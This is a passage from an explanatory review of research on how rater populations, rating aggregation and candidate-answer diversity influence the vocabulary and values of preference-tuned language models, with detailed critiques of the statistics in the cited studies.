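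One count does support Hern. In *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, Chooi (2026) found forms of "delve" 5 times in about 400,000 words of written Nigerian English and 22 times in about 7 million words of American English, so the Nigerian rate was about four times as high. But five occurrences are very few, and Chooi warns that the two collections may cover different kinds of text.

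None of these checks isolated business English, the variety Hern's claim is about. Ugwuanyi's news collection also includes articles published after ChatGPT's release. "Delve into" appeared about 1.5 to 1.7 times per million words in 2018–2022 and 4.7 times in 2023, so some of the differences between countries may reflect how much their journalists use AI.

When Juzek and Ward had ChatGPT-3.5 write biomedical abstracts, it used "delves" 183 times per million words, compared with 0.3 in the PubMed database of published abstracts. Even a fourfold difference between dialects would be small beside that gap, so if the habit came from raters, training must have greatly exaggerated it.

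### A first test, in India

Juzek and Ward compiled a list of 21 words, including "delve", "intricate" and "showcasing", that ChatGPT-3.5 overused and that had spread rapidly through PubMed abstracts since 2020 for no obvious scientific reason. To test whether people prefer text that contains these words, they had ChatGPT write two versions of the same abstract, one with at least three of the words and one with none.

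Little public information exists about chatbots' raters, so the researchers settled on participants in India and recruited 201 through the online platform Prolific. Each participant compared five of these critical pairs, mixed with ten pairs in which neither version contained the words. After the researchers removed inattentive participants and implausibly fast answers, 607 ratings of the critical pairs remained.

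Overall, participants slightly preferred the versions without the suspect words, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.174). This preference came from the 15 pairs in which one version used "delve" in its first sentence. In these pairs, according to the researchers' regression, participants chose the version without the suspect words about 58% of the time (p = 0.023). In the other 15 pairs, they favoured the suspect words by less than two percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no preference.

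Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants had already learned to associate "delve" with chatbots. If so, their reaction is weak evidence about the people who rated answers in 2022, when the word had no such reputation. Still, "delve into" is relatively common in India by Ugwuanyi's counts, and familiarity evidently did not make these participants like it.

Another problem is that the researchers ordered ChatGPT to use particular words, which led to clumsy writing, such as an abstract on spinal injuries whose findings "surpass previous knowledge". Participants may have rejected some abstracts because they were badly written.

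When Juzek and Ward repeated their word counts with the newer GPT-4o-mini, "delves" had fallen from 183 to 23 uses per million words, while "underscores" had risen from 60 to 1,049. They say possible reasons include deliberate correction by OpenAI, a change in raters' tastes, and quirks of their own method.

### A second test, without "delve"

In their next study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), Juzek and Ward identified suspect words by comparing a model before and after tuning. Meta had released its small model Llama 3.2-3B in two forms: Base, which had only learned to predict text, and Instruct, whose further training included DPO on preference pairs. The researchers gave both models the first halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020, and each model wrote over two million words to complete them.

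| Word | Base, uses per million words | Instruct, uses per million words | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 | 8,343% |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 | 4,794% |
| underscore | 4.3 | 124.9 | 2,829% |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 | 2,591% |
| necessitate | 0.6 | 9.6 | 1,477% |

The result for "radar" is an accident of the sample, because several of the abstracts were about radar and Instruct stayed on that topic while Base did not. But Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did, and 813 of them were also significantly more common in Instruct's text than in the real second halves written by humans.

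The counts do not prove that preference data caused the change, because Instruct had also been through instruction tuning and safety training. Juzek and Ward consider preference data the most plausible cause, since they know of no evidence that the other steps produce this kind of overuse.

They then gave each word a score. Writing f(Base) and f(Instruct) for its uses per million words,

score = (1/1000) × 100 × (f(Instruct) − f(Base)) / f(Base)

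Each word's score is its percentage increase divided by a thousand. "Nuanced" scores 8.3 and "underscore" 2.8, while "of", which became only 2% more common, scores 0.002. A text's score is the sum of its words' scores. The method gives enormous weight to words that Base hardly ever used. Base used "nuanced" at a rate of 0.6 per million, or once or twice in its whole output, so the word's score could have been very different with another sample.

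To avoid the clumsy writing of the first study, the researchers did not tell the model which words to use. They reduced 50 abstracts to keywords and had Llama Instruct write 500 new abstracts from each set. They discarded versions with fewer than 90 or more than 110 words, and any that contained "delve" or another of the 21 notorious words, which left 8,710. For each original abstract, they paired the highest-scoring version with the lowest-scoring one, and they kept 30 pairs with large differences in score and similar lengths. The high-scoring versions averaged 7.2 points and 105 words, and the low-scoring ones averaged 1.7 points and 104 words.

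The 400 recruits, again from Prolific, lived in countries of the Global South where English is an official or widely used language. About 90% were in Africa and 10% in Southeast Asia. Each rated up to 20 of the critical pairs and completed simple language and attention checks. The researchers excluded 11 people who completed too few items, 158 who failed the attention checks, and 18 who repeatedly answered faster than anyone could read. These exclusions removed 187 people, nearly half, and left 4,039 ratings, around 135 for each pair.

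Participants preferred the high-scoring version to the low-scoring one 52.4% of the time. If every rating were independent, chance alone would produce a preference this strong in fewer than one in a hundred experiments.

The ratings were not independent, however, since each person contributed up to 20 and all concerned the same 30 pairs. Juzek and Ward also fitted a regression that allows for differences between people and between pairs. It gives the same 52.4%, which they report as highly significant, but their test compares the result with zero when it should compare it with 50%. Their figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the result is only 1.5 standard errors above 50%, with a 95% interval from roughly 49% to 55.5%. The evidence that similar people would show the same lean with other abstracts is therefore weaker than the headline result suggests.

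Participants chose the high-scoring version 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the remaining pairs. The researchers, who had not planned this comparison, suggest that "nuanced" may have stood out to participants as "delve" had in India, but say they would need more data to be sure.

### How far a small lean could grow

The formula from the two-group example, which raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β, applies here too. If the starting model produces both versions equally often and β is 0.1, a preference of 52.4% gives

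(0.524 / 0.476)¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

The tuned model would then give the high-scoring version about 72% of the time. This is an illustration, not an estimate of any real system. The table applies the same calculation to the study's other figures.

| Raters' preference for the high-scoring version | Tuned model gives it |
|---|---|
| 46.6% (pairs with "nuanced") | 20% |
| 49.3% (low end of the interval) | 43% |
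| 52.4% (all pairs) | 72% |
| 54.5% (pairs without "nuanced") | 86% |
| 55.5% (high end of the interval) | 90% |

Even a rater preference for the suspect words that is hard to detect among 4,039 ratings could visibly affect a model. The study's margin of error ranges from a slight decrease in these words to a ninefold increase in their odds.

If the high-scoring version started with a 1% share instead of 50%, a preference of 52.4% would raise its share only to 2.6%. Llama's use of "underscore" grew 29-fold. At β = 0.1, about 58% of raters would have to prefer the answer containing a word for its use to grow that much. A smaller β or repeated rounds of tuning could make up the difference, so the measured preference may be part of the cause but not all of it.

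"Nuanced" is harder to explain because participants tended to reject abstracts that contained it, even though no word in the comparison increased more. Raters may have liked the word before it became associated with chatbots, or something other than their preferences may have made it common.

### Explanations other than dialect

Neither experiment can show that the rater population affects the choices, because neither compared two populations. The researchers varied the text but used roughly the same kind of rater throughout, lay people recruited online in countries where outsourced labelers often live. The results therefore don't separate the effect of location from the effects of expertise or employment. If people in Ohio had made the same choices, where raters live would not explain the overuse. Juzek and Ward write that follow-up work has not yet supported the dialect explanation, and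 they describe several other explanations.

One is age. The participants in the second study were 30 years old on average, and commercial raters also tend to be young. Almost all the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT appeared. Raters may simply have favoured the vocabulary of their generation, and training may then have sped up that trend.

Another possibility is that people who have to judge unfamiliar text quickly may take certain words as a sign of quality, because spotting a word is easier than assessing an argument. The experiment probably understates any such effect, because it paid about $15 an hour, excluded the least attentive participants, and could not ethically recreate the pressures of commercial rating work.

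The task may also encourage this shortcut, even in people with plenty of time. Few lay readers can tell whether a biomedical abstract is sound, and formal vocabulary may reassure them wherever they live. Specialists might react differently, in which case the raters' lack of expertise would matter more than their location. The high-scoring abstracts may also have differed in sentence structure or other features that were not controlled, although the researchers saw no clear pattern when they read the pairs.

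### Later tests

Chooi looked for traces of Nigerian English in finished models. Scale AI, the labeling company OpenAI had used, closed its platform Remotasks to workers in Nigeria between the releases of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. If Meta relied on those workers, Llama 2 should show more traces of Nigerian English than Llama 3.1.

Chooi had the base and tuned versions of both models answer the same prompts and counted every two-word sequence in their answers. The Jensen–Shannon distance between two sets of counts is 0 when their proportions are identical and 1 when they share no sequences. For each model, Chooi calculated

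D = distance from American English − distance from Nigerian English

so that a higher D means a model is relatively closer to Nigerian English. The two base models had similar values. Tuning raised D for Llama 2 and lowered it, by a smaller amount, for Llama 3.1. Tuned Llama 2 also preferred "it is" and "is not", while tuned Llama 3.1 moved toward "it's". Chooi connects this with the prestige of formal English in Nigeria, where most people learn the language at school.

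This is the most direct evidence that raters' dialect could affect a model's style, but it assumes that Nigerians rated Llama 2's answers. Chooi has no direct evidence of this, though he considers it highly likely that Meta used Scale AI's workers. Meta may also have changed its example answers or its instructions about tone between the two models. Because the Nigerian collection contains only written English, a shift toward it may partly be a shift toward formal writing in general. Chooi reasonably replies that a general effect of tuning would have made both models more formal, but this doesn't rule out a decision by Meta to make the later model more casual.

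The results for "delve" itself do little to support Hern's explanation. Tuning raised the number of occurrences from 1 to 7 in Llama 2's answers and from 2 to 12 in Llama 3.1's. Chooi rightly considers these numbers too small to settle anything. Still, Llama 3.1, which supposedly had no Nigerian raters, used the word at least as often as Llama 2, which did. Llama 3.1 could have picked it up from text written by other chatbots.

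The overuse also occurs in other languages. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, compared text by GPT-4.1-mini with human news writing and found that the model overused verbs meaning "emphasize" or "highlight" in 24 of the 34 languages, including Finnish and Turkish. A habit of Nigerian English can't explain this directly. Juzek suggests that preferences learned mainly from feedback on English may spread to words with similar meanings in other languages, so English-speaking raters could still be the source. But the favoured words differ between developers. In English, the GPT model's ranking of overused words correlated at 0.85 with Anthropic's Claude Haiku's and at only 0.46 with Google's Gemini's. Different raters, instructions or training texts could cause such a gap.

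*Isolating LLM Lexical Bias* (Ming, Hernandez and Juzek, 2026) extended the comparison of human text, base models and tuned models to six model families. It also examined whether preference tuning moves models toward a "language of prestige", a shift that could occur without the influence of any one dialect.

Apparently no one has yet tested directly whether location affects these preferences by giving the same pairs of texts to raters in, say, Lagos, Manila and Chicago. That test would cover only part of Hern's explanation, which also concerned the example answers workers wrote. To test the effect of those answers, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models on answers written by people from different countries.

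## Models tuned on different groups of American and German raters

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, directly tested whether the choice of rater population affects the tuned model. They tuned the same models separately on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black raters. All were lay raters recruited through Prolific who worked under the same instructions, so the groups did not differ in expertise or employment. Some lived in the United States and some in Germany, which also allows a limited check on the effect of location.

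### What the groups rated

The researchers took prompts about gender from public collections of provocative or biased questions, including one about why Australian women are so aggressive. A small model with no safety training wrote the answers. For some of them, the researchers told it to respond as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy, or an empathetic person. The answers ranged from violent fantasies to kind reassurance. German participants read machine translations that a native speaker had checked.

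Between September 2024 and January 2025, 1,095 people rated five answers each. They marked on a five-point scale how strongly they agreed that each answer was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive and open, helpful, or stereotyped about gender. "Toxic" meant rude, disrespectful, threatening or hostile to a group, while "emotionally aware" meant that the model had correctly recognized and considered the user's feelings. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 prompt–answer pairs. About three people rated each pair, and they gave different ratings 85% of the time. Of the answers rated emotionally aware, 21% were also rated toxic.

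Ali and colleagues then estimated how much each group's ratings differed from a reference group's, after adjusting for country, gender, age, politics and ethnicity. The last column below shows their odds ratios converted to percentages for an answer on which the reference group is evenly split.

| Group and reference group | Quality | Odds ratio | Agreement if 50% of the reference group agree |
|---|---|---|---|
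| Men, compared with women | Toxic | 0.82 | 45% |
| Men, compared with women | Stereotyped | 0.79 | 44% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Sensitive | 1.28 | 56% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Emotionally aware | 1.27 | 56% |
| Black, compared with White | Sensitive | 1.58 | 61% |
| Black, compared with White | Emotionally aware | 1.44 | 59% |
| Aged 51–60, compared with 18–30 | Helpful | 0.59 | 37% |

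The paper describes the first result as men rating the answers 18% less toxic, but the 18% refers to odds, and the gap between men and women is at most about five percentage points. These seven differences are the only significant ones among the 70 in the full results. All have p-values of 0.01 or less. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 70, so most of the seven are probably real.

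The main results table leaves out country, but the supplement shows no significant difference between Germans and Americans on any of the five qualities. The largest gap was in helpfulness, where the odds ratio for Germans was 0.86 (p = 0.073). For toxicity, the odds ratio was 0.93, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.80 to 1.08, so the gap between countries could still be as large as the one between men and women.

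This is only weak evidence that location doesn't matter. Germany and the United States are both rich Western countries, and the researchers did not tune separate American and German models. The adjustment for politics and ethnicity also makes the comparison less useful to a developer deciding where to recruit, because it removes the effect of political and ethnic differences between German and American pools.

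### How the tuned models differed

The researchers used DPO to tune seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. All seven were "uncensored" versions, which are more willing than ordinary chat models to produce offensive text. DPO requires pairs of answers, but participants had scored one answer at a time, so the researchers treated the higher-rated answer in each pair as chosen and the lower-rated one as rejected. Since each person saw only five answers, the two scores in a pair must usually have come from different people.

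GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then gave each of the tuned models' answers a toxicity score between 0 and 1. It also scored emotional awareness as 1 if present and 0 if absent.

| Raters whose models are compared | Quality | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | 0.010 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | 0.001 |
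| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 | 0.002 |

In the first result, the judge rated about five more answers in every hundred as emotionally aware when the model was tuned on liberals' ratings. That is sizeable, since tuning on everyone's ratings of emotional awareness raised the score by only 0.083. The choice of group mattered less for toxicity. Tuning on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered the score by 0.242, about seven times the difference between the models tuned on women's and men's ratings.

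The first two results are puzzling because conservative and Black participants had given the original answers higher marks for emotional awareness, yet the models tuned on their ratings scored lower. Generosity alone can't explain this, because DPO uses only which of the two answers was rated higher. If every conservative had added one point to every score, the preference pairs would have stayed the same, and so would the model. The groups may have ranked the answers differently, or generous raters may have given so many answers top marks that fewer pairs differed in score. The regression compares average ratings, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

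Models tuned on women's toxicity ratings and models tuned on men's did not differ significantly in emotional awareness (p = 0.86). Models tuned on emotional awareness ratings from different political or ethnic groups did not differ significantly in toxicity (p = 0.50 and 0.88, respectively). Ali and colleagues conclude that a group's influence is specific to the quality it rates.

However, tuning on either quality also improved the other. Models tuned only on toxicity ratings gained 0.068 in emotional awareness, almost as much as those tuned on emotional awareness. Tuning on emotional awareness lowered toxicity by about 0.146. Almost any sensible feedback probably improves both qualities in models that start out this rude. A developer could therefore change qualities that raters never scored, even if the choice between two groups of raters affects only the quality they scored.

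### Would other raters produce the same differences?

The group differences were consistent across the seven models, so they are unlikely to be accidents of a single training run. But all seven models learned from the same people, so a new sample of liberals and conservatives, or of White and Black raters, might produce a different result.

This matters most for the ethnic comparison. The study's 138 Black participants could supply at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness, spread over 1,761 answers. If the researchers drew an equal number of White ratings at random, about two thirds of the answers in each set would have been missing from the other. The models may therefore differ partly because they learned from different answers.

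Ali and colleagues do not report tuning models on two random halves of the White raters, which would be a useful check. If those two models also differed by about 0.04, ethnicity would not be needed to explain the gap between White and Black raters.

Members of the same group also disagreed a great deal. For toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.33 among conservatives, 0.35 among White raters, 0.38 among women, 0.38 among men, 0.39 among liberals and 0.44 among Black raters. The last figure is particularly uncertain because probably only about a hundred answers had two or more Black raters. A model tuned on women's ratings therefore learns an average of ratings that often differ.

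Some of that disagreement is probably noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons of chatbot answers after three days. They favoured the same answer 74% of the time when their first preference had been strong, but only 59% when it had been slight. People this inconsistent with themselves would show limited agreement with each other even if they all had the same tastes.

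### Keeping, averaging or discarding disagreement

Ali and colleagues also tested five ways of combining conflicting toxicity ratings from raters in all groups. The middle column shows roughly how many ratings each method leaves for training, calculated from the study's totals.

| Method | Ratings left | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each answer | 1,761 | −0.229 |
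| Majority vote, with ties broken at random | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Keep one person's rating of each answer | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | about 260 | −0.039 |

In this study, how the researchers combined ratings affected toxicity more than whether the ratings came from women or men. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.084 more than majority vote did, while the models tuned on women's and men's ratings differed by 0.035. Toxicity also depended on the training algorithm. When the researchers tuned for both qualities at once, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159, while GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, lowered it by 0.020.

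The researchers argue that disagreement is a meaningful signal, and that majority voting and consensus filtering suppress minority views. The poor result for unanimous answers is weak evidence for this, because keeping only those answers left less than 5% of the ratings. They were probably also the most obvious answers, so a model could learn less from them.

Comparing averaging with majority vote is fairer, because both leave one score per answer. If three people rate an answer's toxicity as 2, 2 and 5, the majority vote is 2 but the average is 3, so the strong objection still affects the average. If the ratings are 2, 4 and 5, there is no majority, and majority vote picks one of them at random. This must happen often with three raters and five options, which probably explains why majority vote did barely better than keeping one person's rating.

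Averaging also hides who disagreed and by how much, yet it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. The benefit may therefore come from having a more precise score for each answer. Averaging gives minority views some weight, but it also cancels careless ratings, and this experiment can't separate these effects. Results for different rating scales also suggest that precision helps. Reducing the five-point scale to three points lowered the improvement from 0.242 to 0.225, and reducing the scale to two points lowered the improvement to 0.198, although the two-point version also dropped all neutral ratings.

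*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes how chatbots already in public use were repeatedly improved, supports the view that models can average out noise. Three people judged each pair of answers. Models trained on all the conflicting labels, or on one label chosen at random, still did well at predicting the choices on which all three agreed. Developers evidently don't need unanimous raters to train a useful model. But the test measured only how well models predicted these shared preferences, so it can't show whether they also learned minority preferences.

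Developers can also estimate how reliable each rater is and give unreliable ones less weight. *RE-PO* (2025) tried this on MultiPref, a public dataset with 227 identified raters. A version of Meta's Llama 3 8B tuned this way won 41.1% of answer comparisons on an automated benchmark that adjusts for length, up from 36.7% with ordinary DPO. Many changes of raters would probably bring a smaller gain. But the benchmark measures general answer quality, so it can't show whether the weighting gave too little influence to raters with unusual but sincere preferences.

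### Who decides what counts as better

Ali and colleagues describe the models tuned on liberal, White and female feedback as improved relative to the others. For emotional awareness, this claim depends on trusting GPT-4o-mini's scores. Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with those scores 85% of the time on average. Random errors in the other 15% would largely cancel out over many answers, but errors would not cancel out if the scores consistently favored one group's idea of emotional awareness. The model tuned on White raters' feedback could then score higher even if Black readers found its answers colder.

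Some evidence suggests that model judges have such leanings. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) found that the default ratings of GPT-4o and Claude were closer to those of some racial and age groups than others. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested 23 open models on ratings of politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. When the models were not told whose view to take, their ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated raters. Instruction-tuned models' agreement scores were on average 0.047 higher with White raters than with Black raters, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) found that models' content moderation judgments across several datasets were furthest from those of young men in sub-Saharan Africa.

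These results make the comparison between White and Black raters harder to trust than the one between women and men, since Occhipinti and colleagues found that models matched both genders about equally well. None of the results settles the matter for GPT-4o-mini and emotional awareness. Asking a judge to take the missing perspective may not help. When Occhipinti and colleagues told instruction-tuned models to rate offensiveness as a Black person would, the models' ratings moved further from Black raters' judgments.

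In a better test, people from both groups would rate the answers of both tuned models. If Black raters preferred the model trained on Black raters' feedback, its lower score would reflect the judge's standard. If both groups preferred the other model, the case for calling that model better would be stronger. Emotional awareness is also partly a factual matter, because a rater can misjudge what a user is feeling. The study had no expert raters, so it doesn't show whether a trained psychologist would have agreed with either group.

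### Groups and individuals

Other evidence suggests that a rater's demographic group does little to help predict that person's ratings. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined five public datasets containing 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people. The tasks included judging how offensive a comment was, how polite an email was, and whether a chatbot conversation was safe. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B to predict each person's rating from the text alone, the text plus the person's age, gender, race and education, or the text plus the person's ID number.

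Demographic information helped somewhat when the model had already seen other ratings from the same person, but the identification number helped much more, and adding demographics to the number brought no further substantial gain. Demographics made almost no difference for people the model had never seen.

Orlikowski and colleagues then looked at which raters had become easier to predict. Demographic information helped mainly with raters whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the data, and brought no consistent gain for those with common profiles. The model apparently used rare profiles to identify individuals and learned little about how groups such as older women tend to rate.

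This is consistent with the group differences in the American and German study. Suppose 50% of women and 45% of men consider an answer toxic, and the pool contains equal numbers of each. Guessing "not toxic" for everyone would be right 52.5% of the time, and knowing each person's gender couldn't improve that. But a difference too small to help predict individual ratings can still affect a model, because tuning exaggerates majorities. Suppose 50% of women and 45% of men prefer answer A to answer B, and the model initially chooses each equally often. With β = 0.1, the tuning formula gives a model that chooses A half the time after training on women and about 12% of the time after training on men.

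Ali and colleagues measured far smaller gaps, perhaps because they averaged over many prompts, most of which are less finely balanced. Still, a developer who replaces one large group of raters with another may change a model in ways that couldn't be predicted from any one rater's profile.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), a study of advice, found little difference between groups even on average. The researchers asked 550 people, mostly from the United States and the United Kingdom, to choose between two courses of action in everyday dilemmas, such as whether a manager who is as frightened of layoffs as the team should admit it. Ten people judged each of the 2,262 dilemmas.

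Americans, English people and participants of other nationalities all chose the more empathetic action 42% of the time. Women chose it 41% of the time and men 43%. Some gaps were a little larger; participants aged 18 to 34, for instance, chose it 47% of the time, compared with 41% or 42% in the older groups. But these are averages over many dilemmas, so two groups could choose empathy equally often in different situations. Taubenfeld and colleagues also give no breakdown by politics or ethnicity, the traits behind the tuned models' differences in emotional awareness.

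Age mattered more in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), which compared how different groups rank chatbots. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. A model from the French company Mistral ranked second among British people aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those aged 55 and over. The American and German study was poorly suited to detecting such differences because only 140 of its participants were over 50.

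Experience with the subject may predict ratings better than any of these traits. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), participants' age, gender and education did not significantly predict how they rated answers from chatbots and human therapists. Whether they had been in therapy did, and the effect varied by chatbot. A demographically balanced pool of raters would not guarantee a balance of people with and without that experience.

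## What 15,000 people in five countries preferred

Raters can choose only among the answers they are shown. The American and German study used some answers written in contrasting roles, which gave people with different values something to disagree about. Developers more often ask a model the same question several times and show raters the answers, which may differ in little more than wording. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) investigated how much this practice limits what a model can learn from its raters. Their project at Meta, Community Alignment, consists of a survey, a series of tuning experiments and a public dataset. It appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026.

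### Everyday requests, four answers each

The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample matched its country's population on age, gender, education and region, and the American sample also matched on race. Participants read 20 everyday requests, drawn at random from a list of 60, and picked the best of four answers to each. Half of the Indian participants read in Hindi and half in English, and everyone else read in their country's main language.

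The researchers had hand-picked three of the four answers to express different values. Most sets of answers varied along one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, which stress religion, family ties, authority and national pride, to secular-rational values, which stress reason and individual choice. The second runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which favour autonomy, tolerance and a say in public decisions.

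The traditional answer to "Help me talk to my mom" recommended obedience and gratitude, the secular-rational one treated the conversation as a problem to analyse, and a balanced one combined honesty with respect. In the survival version of a story about talking trees, an old beech warned of a drought, while in the self-expression version a young willow confessed that it wanted to be a poet. The fourth answer in each set was the default response from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

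Zhang and colleagues scored each secular-rational or self-expression choice as 1, each balanced choice as 0.5 and each traditional or survival choice as 0, and averaged each person's scores. In all five countries, the averages peaked near "balanced" and spread widely in every direction. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, and had GPT-4o classify the answers. In English, nearly every model's answers fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side. The researchers took the lowest score that any model received on each dimension and found that only 41% of people scored at least that high on both.

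The distributions for the five countries looked similar. Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions separate countries well on survey questions about God or abortion, but these participants were judging wedding toasts and travel tips. For such requests, a developer that moved its recruiting from France to Brazil might change the average preference very little, even though two Brazilians can want quite different answers.

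The contrast between varied people and uniform models is weaker than the 41% suggests, because the main analysis leaves out every choice of the default Llama answer. People picked that answer 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with 25% if they had picked at random. They may have liked its values, or just found it more natural than answers written to illustrate a value. The researchers excluded it because it often gave people a second secular-rational or self-expression option. When they included it, scores shifted toward self-expression, but many people in every country still leaned toward survival values. The share of people's choices that went to the default answer is also the clearest difference between countries in the survey. The default answers evidently appealed more to Americans than to Indians, though translation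 into Hindi may account for part of the gap.

Excluding the default answer also leaves few choices per person. About 14 of each participant's 20 requests concerned the two dimensions, or seven each if the split was even. An American who picked the default 61% of the time would have about three choices left on each dimension. Even if people picked among the other three answers at random, averages of three choices would spread widely around "balanced", and about 40% of people would score balanced or higher on both dimensions. The spread therefore shows that people did not all want the same answer, but not that their values differ consistently from one request to the next.

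### Nobody can choose what is not offered

When the 21 models each wrote four answers to a request in the usual way, the four included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time, on average, and at least one survival-oriented answer 30% of the time. If a developer hired raters who always pick a traditional answer when they see one, they could do so in only 15 comparisons out of 100. In the other 85, they would choose by length, tone or some other quality. If the developer replaced them with raters who never want a traditional answer, only those 15 choices would have to change.

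Raising a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks its next word, made the wording of its responses more varied but did not reliably increase the variety of values they expressed.

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a user writes, "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" The left column below summarizes four answers GPT-4o gave independently, and the right column summarizes four it gave when they asked for deliberately different answers.

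| Four independent answers | Four deliberately different answers |
|---|---|
| Of course; is there a task you're avoiding, or do you just want to chat? | Let's chat; you may need a break or some company |
| Of course; what's on your mind? | Let's talk through the task instead |
| Of course; it happens to the best of us | Try working on it for just five minutes |
| Of course; talking about the task can help you tackle it | Let's chat; life isn't all about productivity |

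Suppose one group of raters thinks work should come first and another thinks rest matters more. In the left-hand set, only the last answer favors work, and only slightly. If 28% of the first group and 22% of the second pick it, a researcher would need about 800 raters from each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. In the right-hand set, two answers steer the user back to the task. If 80% of the first group and 20% of the second pick one of those, about ten raters from each group would be enough. A model tuned on a modest number of left-hand comparisons would be much the same whichever group the developer hired.

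Existing preference data seems to have this problem. *Value Drifts* (2025) examined two widely used datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's early helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and found that most chosen and rejected answers differed mainly in length, tone or writing style, and only slightly in stance. This may be why preference tuning in that study barely changed the values that models had learned from example answers at the previous stage.

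### Asking one model for four different answers

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose a short instruction that asks one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of answer makes a second of the same kind less likely. It raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer from 30% to 53%, although the instruction mentioned neither value.

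To test whether models learn more from such sets, the researchers took about 6,000 opening prompts from PRISM, the dataset introduced in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024). They paired the prompts with three kinds of candidate answers: PRISM's original answers from 21 models, independent answers from Llama 3.3 70B, and deliberately varied answers from the same Llama model.

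GPT-4o replaced the human raters. For each of the four values, it picked the answer that best expressed that value, and the researchers tuned models on its choices. The table shows results for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, which they first trained on the chosen answers and then tuned with DPO. The percentages are win rates against the original model, also judged by GPT-4o, so 50% means tuning did not move the model toward the value.

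| Value the judge wanted | Independent answers, one model | Independent answers, 21 models | Varied answers, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

The four versions of the judge resemble four groups of raters whose preferences are much clearer and more opposed than those of any real groups would be. Yet when a judge that always favored traditional answers chose among independent answers from one model, the resulting model was no more traditional than the original. Drawing candidate answers from 21 models helped less than changing the instruction given to one model.

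The researchers ran the same test with a larger model and three other methods, and varied candidates nearly always did better. The exception was a method without tuning, in which the 8B model's prompt included ten preferred answers. For survival values, its win rate was 43% with the varied answers and 49% with PRISM's. Gains for secular-rational values were often small, and some win rates stayed near 55%, perhaps because the models already favored those values.

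These win rates measure only the target value. When asked about organic food, one model tuned on varied answers for secular-rational values called its superiority a myth and said that genetic modification had been happening in the wild for millions of years. The model tuned on independent answers weighed arguments on both sides. Zhang and colleagues do not recommend deploying models tuned for a single value, and used them only to test what models could learn from each kind of data. The same judge chose the training answers and scored the results, so the comparison between kinds of candidates is fair. But human raters would probably produce smaller gains, because they are less consistent than a judge applying one definition.

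*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examines an earlier paper that described language models as a hivemind. It finds that much of the similarity measured in that paper arises because the answers respond to the same prompt, though some similarity remains after allowing for this. It also finds that prompting reliably makes answers more diverse, which supports the remedy. Its criticism doesn't apply directly to the Meta survey, which compared the values in models' answers with the values in the answers people chose.

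### The people behind 233,319 comparisons

Using this method, the Meta team collected the Community Alignment dataset in two waves, in April–May and September–October 2025. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, 66% of them in languages other than English. In the first turn of each conversation, raters saw three deliberately varied answers and one default answer from Llama 3.3 70B. For 44% of comparisons, they also explained their choice in writing. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how preferences differ on the same prompt.

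These raters were both outsourced labelers and local raters. A data labeling company hired them and paid them between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. They rated answers in a language of their own country. Their instructions told them to rely only on personal opinion and to ignore what the company might value. In Coyne's terms, they provided evidence about what people want rather than an extension of the designers' judgment. The team still checked their work and removed more than 350 people for problems such as failing attention tests or giving poor explanations.

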